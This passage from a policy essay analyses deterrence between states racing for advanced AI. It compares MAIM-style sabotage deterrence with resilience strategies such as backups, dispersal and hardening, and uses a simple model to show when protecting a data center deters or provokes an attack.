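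Threatening to close a data center in retaliation might not deter a state that is losing an AI race. Mueller notes that such a state might gladly give up its own weaker AI program to destroy the leader's, as a chess player gives up a rook to take a queen. To deter such a state, the leader would have to threaten something the rival valued more, or make its own program harder to destroy.

Mazarr makes resilience the center of a wider strategy that he calls Resilient Equilibrium. It has four parts:

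- The United States and China would formally commit not to attack each other's AI development, and would show restraint in using new AI capabilities.
- Each would improve its intelligence about AI progress, accidents and the source of attacks.
- Each would keep investing so that it didn't fall decisively behind.
- Both would make their societies and AI facilities more resilient.

For the facilities, Mazarr suggests concealment, dispersal, active defense, hardening and spare capacity. He also wants hospitals, utilities and other services to prepare to work in what he calls degraded modes, without some of their systems. If a power company can run for two weeks without its AI tools, a rival can't pressure the government by causing a two-week outage.

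Mazarr's strategy depends on his forecast that superintelligence will come from many small steps and advance unevenly, so that no single moment would give one country complete dominance. A government that shared this view would have less reason to attack and could focus on preparing for smaller dangers. He accepts that promises of restraint might not hold if one country seemed to be approaching a sudden threshold.

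Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy relies less on this forecast. It is meant to avoid disaster however AI develops and to keep future leaders' options open. In nuclear planning, "riding out" an attack means absorbing it and responding afterward. A government that can do this doesn't have to act on the first warning, which may be false. A president who knew that a company could restart its training run next week would likewise have more time to find out whether an outage was an attack.

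Frelinger and Mueller also want the United States to develop ways to counter new military capabilities that a rival gains from AI. These countermeasures could undermine the reassurance that the rest of the strategy provides, because a rival may not be able to tell whether a new defensive weapon, unlike a tested backup, could also support an attack.

Resilience may also help a country in other ways. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that countries that manage AI accidents well could overtake the early leaders.

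### The comparison with missile defense

The original MAIM proposal compares fortified data centers with defenses against nuclear missiles. A country with a good missile defense could attack first, destroy most of its enemy's missiles and intercept the rest. An enemy that expected this might build more missiles or attack before the defense was ready. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited such defenses so that the United States and the Soviet Union would both remain vulnerable.

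Under MAIM, fear of sabotage restrains states as fear of retaliation did in the Cold War. A state that could protect its project could pursue dominance without that fear. The proposal therefore recommends an understanding that states won't fortify large data centers, and warns that even a rumor of fortification could cause alarm.

Hendrycks and Khoja treat hardening as evidence of hostile intentions. They argue that rivals could justifiably consider stronger measures against a state that hardened its project and refused inspections, and they warn that a secret, heavily hardened race would lead to panic.

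The best reply is Mueller's observation that most resilience measures provide little offensive power compared with the tools of conventional war. An offline backup, for example, can't shoot down a missile or disable a foreign command center. Supporters of MAIM can answer that the protected AI project may itself produce a weapon, so anything that keeps it running helps its owner gain a decisive advantage. That answer is strong if superintelligence is close and would give its owner lasting control, but much weaker if AI brings gradual gains that rivals can copy.

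The treaty banned a nationwide missile defense but originally let each side defend its capital and one field of long-range missiles. Defending a missile field could be stabilizing because it made a disarming first strike harder. This suggests that an agreement on AI could ban some kinds of fortification and allow others. But the treaty doesn't show which to allow, because an AI data center is rarely part of the force that would retaliate.

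An agreement to stay vulnerable would also be difficult to carry out. Mueller points out that the American AI industry is large, has many duplicate parts and belongs mainly to private companies. The US government would have to tell those companies to leave out protections that their customers, insurers and, in some cases, regulators want. Inspectors would struggle to confirm that a company had no hidden backup of a frontier model, because the weights fit on a few drives.

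Leaving software weak would also give a rival little reassurance. Mueller argues that vulnerability reassures others only if they believe they could inflict enough harm to stop bad behavior, and a two-week outage would be too little. Vulnerability to missiles is what would matter in such a crisis, and backups do not remove it. A state could therefore protect its data against hackers and still be exposed to missile strikes, the final threat on which MAIM depends.

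### When a rival might turn to missiles

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) expect security at the most important AI projects to improve greatly, partly because the projects could use many AI systems to find and fix their own software flaws. They worry that if cyberattacks and other sabotage stopped working, a rival that wanted to stop a project could threaten only missile strikes. The rival might then fire at the wrong data center because the other side had hidden its most advanced work, and the mistake could lead to nuclear war.

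This is a criticism of relying on MAIM rather than advice to leave data centers unprotected. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are unsure whether deterrence by sabotage is wise and put more trust in international cooperation. They also note that the danger arises even if cyberattacks are still possible but can't do enough damage. If most software attacks cause outages of only a week or two, a rival that needs a delay of many months may already find them inadequate.

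A simple model shows when protection prevents an attack and when it leads to a worse one. Suppose the downside for the attacker is 1 for a cyberattack and 20 for a missile strike, mainly because a strike could start a war. A missile strike delays the project by nine months. A cyberattack delays it by three months if the site is poorly protected and by half a month if it has good backups and spare parts. The value of each option to the attacker is the number of months of delay times the gain from each month, minus the downside.

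| Gain from one month's delay | Cyberattack, poor protection | Cyberattack, good protection | Missile strike | Effect of protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −0.5 | −11 | Prevents a cyberattack |
| 3 | 8 | 0.5 | 7 | Replaces a cyberattack with a missile strike |
| 5 | 14 | 1.5 | 25 | None, because the attacker prefers missiles anyway |

Protection prevents an attack in the first row, where the attacker is only moderately worried about the project, but provokes a missile strike in the second. With these numbers, protection leads the attacker to use missiles only when the gain is between about 2.2 and 3.2 per month. The attacker doesn't use missiles below that range, and above it would have used them even against a poorly protected site.

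Peacetime rivals are probably in the first row most of the time. The United States and China have had strong reasons to slow each other's AI work, but neither has bombed the other's data centers. They could move into the second row in a crisis if one believed the other was close to a decisive advantage.

There are two ways to narrow the dangerous range. The owner could disperse its facilities to make a missile strike less effective. If a strike delayed the project by only three months, it would be worth −11 in the second row instead of 7, and the attacker would be left with a weak cyberattack. Or the owner's government could raise the expected cost of a missile strike. If that cost were 30 instead of 20, the strike would be worth −3.

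A nuclear power can deter missile strikes on its facilities more easily than the UAE can. A Chinese missile strike on a facility in Indiana would be an attack on American territory, and China would have to expect a military response. The United States therefore already has a strong deterrent against the kind of strike that better cybersecurity might encourage. The UAE is more exposed, as the Gulf strikes showed, and has more reason to pay for dispersal and air defense.

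The critics' best answer is that a desperate government may not weigh these consequences calmly. If its leaders believed that losing the AI race would end their country's independence, they might accept a risk of war that looked irrational to outsiders. In that situation, a cyberattack that caused a three-month delay could give diplomats time to find a settlement. But the facility's owner would have to leave its data exposed every day, to criminals as well as governments, so that a rival could carry out such an attack in a rare crisis.

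### Protection against criminals and against a major power

An AI developer needs protection against criminals whatever it thinks about deterrence. Ransom gangs steal passwords, erase backups and look for companies that will pay to get back online. Offline backups, separate networks, fast patching and attack rehearsals deal with most of this threat, and banks and hospitals use the same measures.

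A major power can spend years studying one site, recruit an employee, tamper with equipment before delivery or fire missiles at it. Protecting a facility against all these threats might require duplicate chips, guarded supply chains, secret locations, bunkers and air defenses. These measures cost much more and are more likely to alarm a rival, because few ordinary businesses need them.

Suppose a foreign government thinks there is a 10 percent chance that an AI project is a bid for dominance. It expects 95 percent of bids for dominance to keep offline backups, compared with 90 percent of ordinary projects. Discovering a backup should raise its estimate only to about 10.5 percent. If it expects half of bids for dominance but only 5 percent of ordinary projects to build bunkers, discovering a bunker should raise its estimate to about 53 percent.

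The strength of that inference depends on location. In the UAE, a company has an obvious reason to build underground, because Iran has already hit data centers there and has named Stargate UAE as a target. A bunker under a site in Indiana would be harder to explain. If 40 percent of ordinary projects in the Gulf went underground, discovering a bunker there would raise the estimate only to about 12 percent.

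Spare parts and reserve capacity are useful against both kinds of attacker. A spare transformer also protects against storms and manufacturing faults, so it should cause a rival little alarm. A second set of 100,000 chips might be a reserve, but its owner could also use it to double the size of the next training run, so a rival would have good reason to count those chips as part of the project.

Mueller warns that private companies may resist sacrificing efficiency for resilience if they doubt the threat. Companies already have a commercial reason to keep backups and practice recovery because of cybercrime. They have much less reason to buy air defenses or duplicate a whole cluster against an attack that may never come, especially if their competitors don't. A government that wants that level of protection will probably have to require it or pay for it, which would make it easier for a rival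 to see the data center as a military project.
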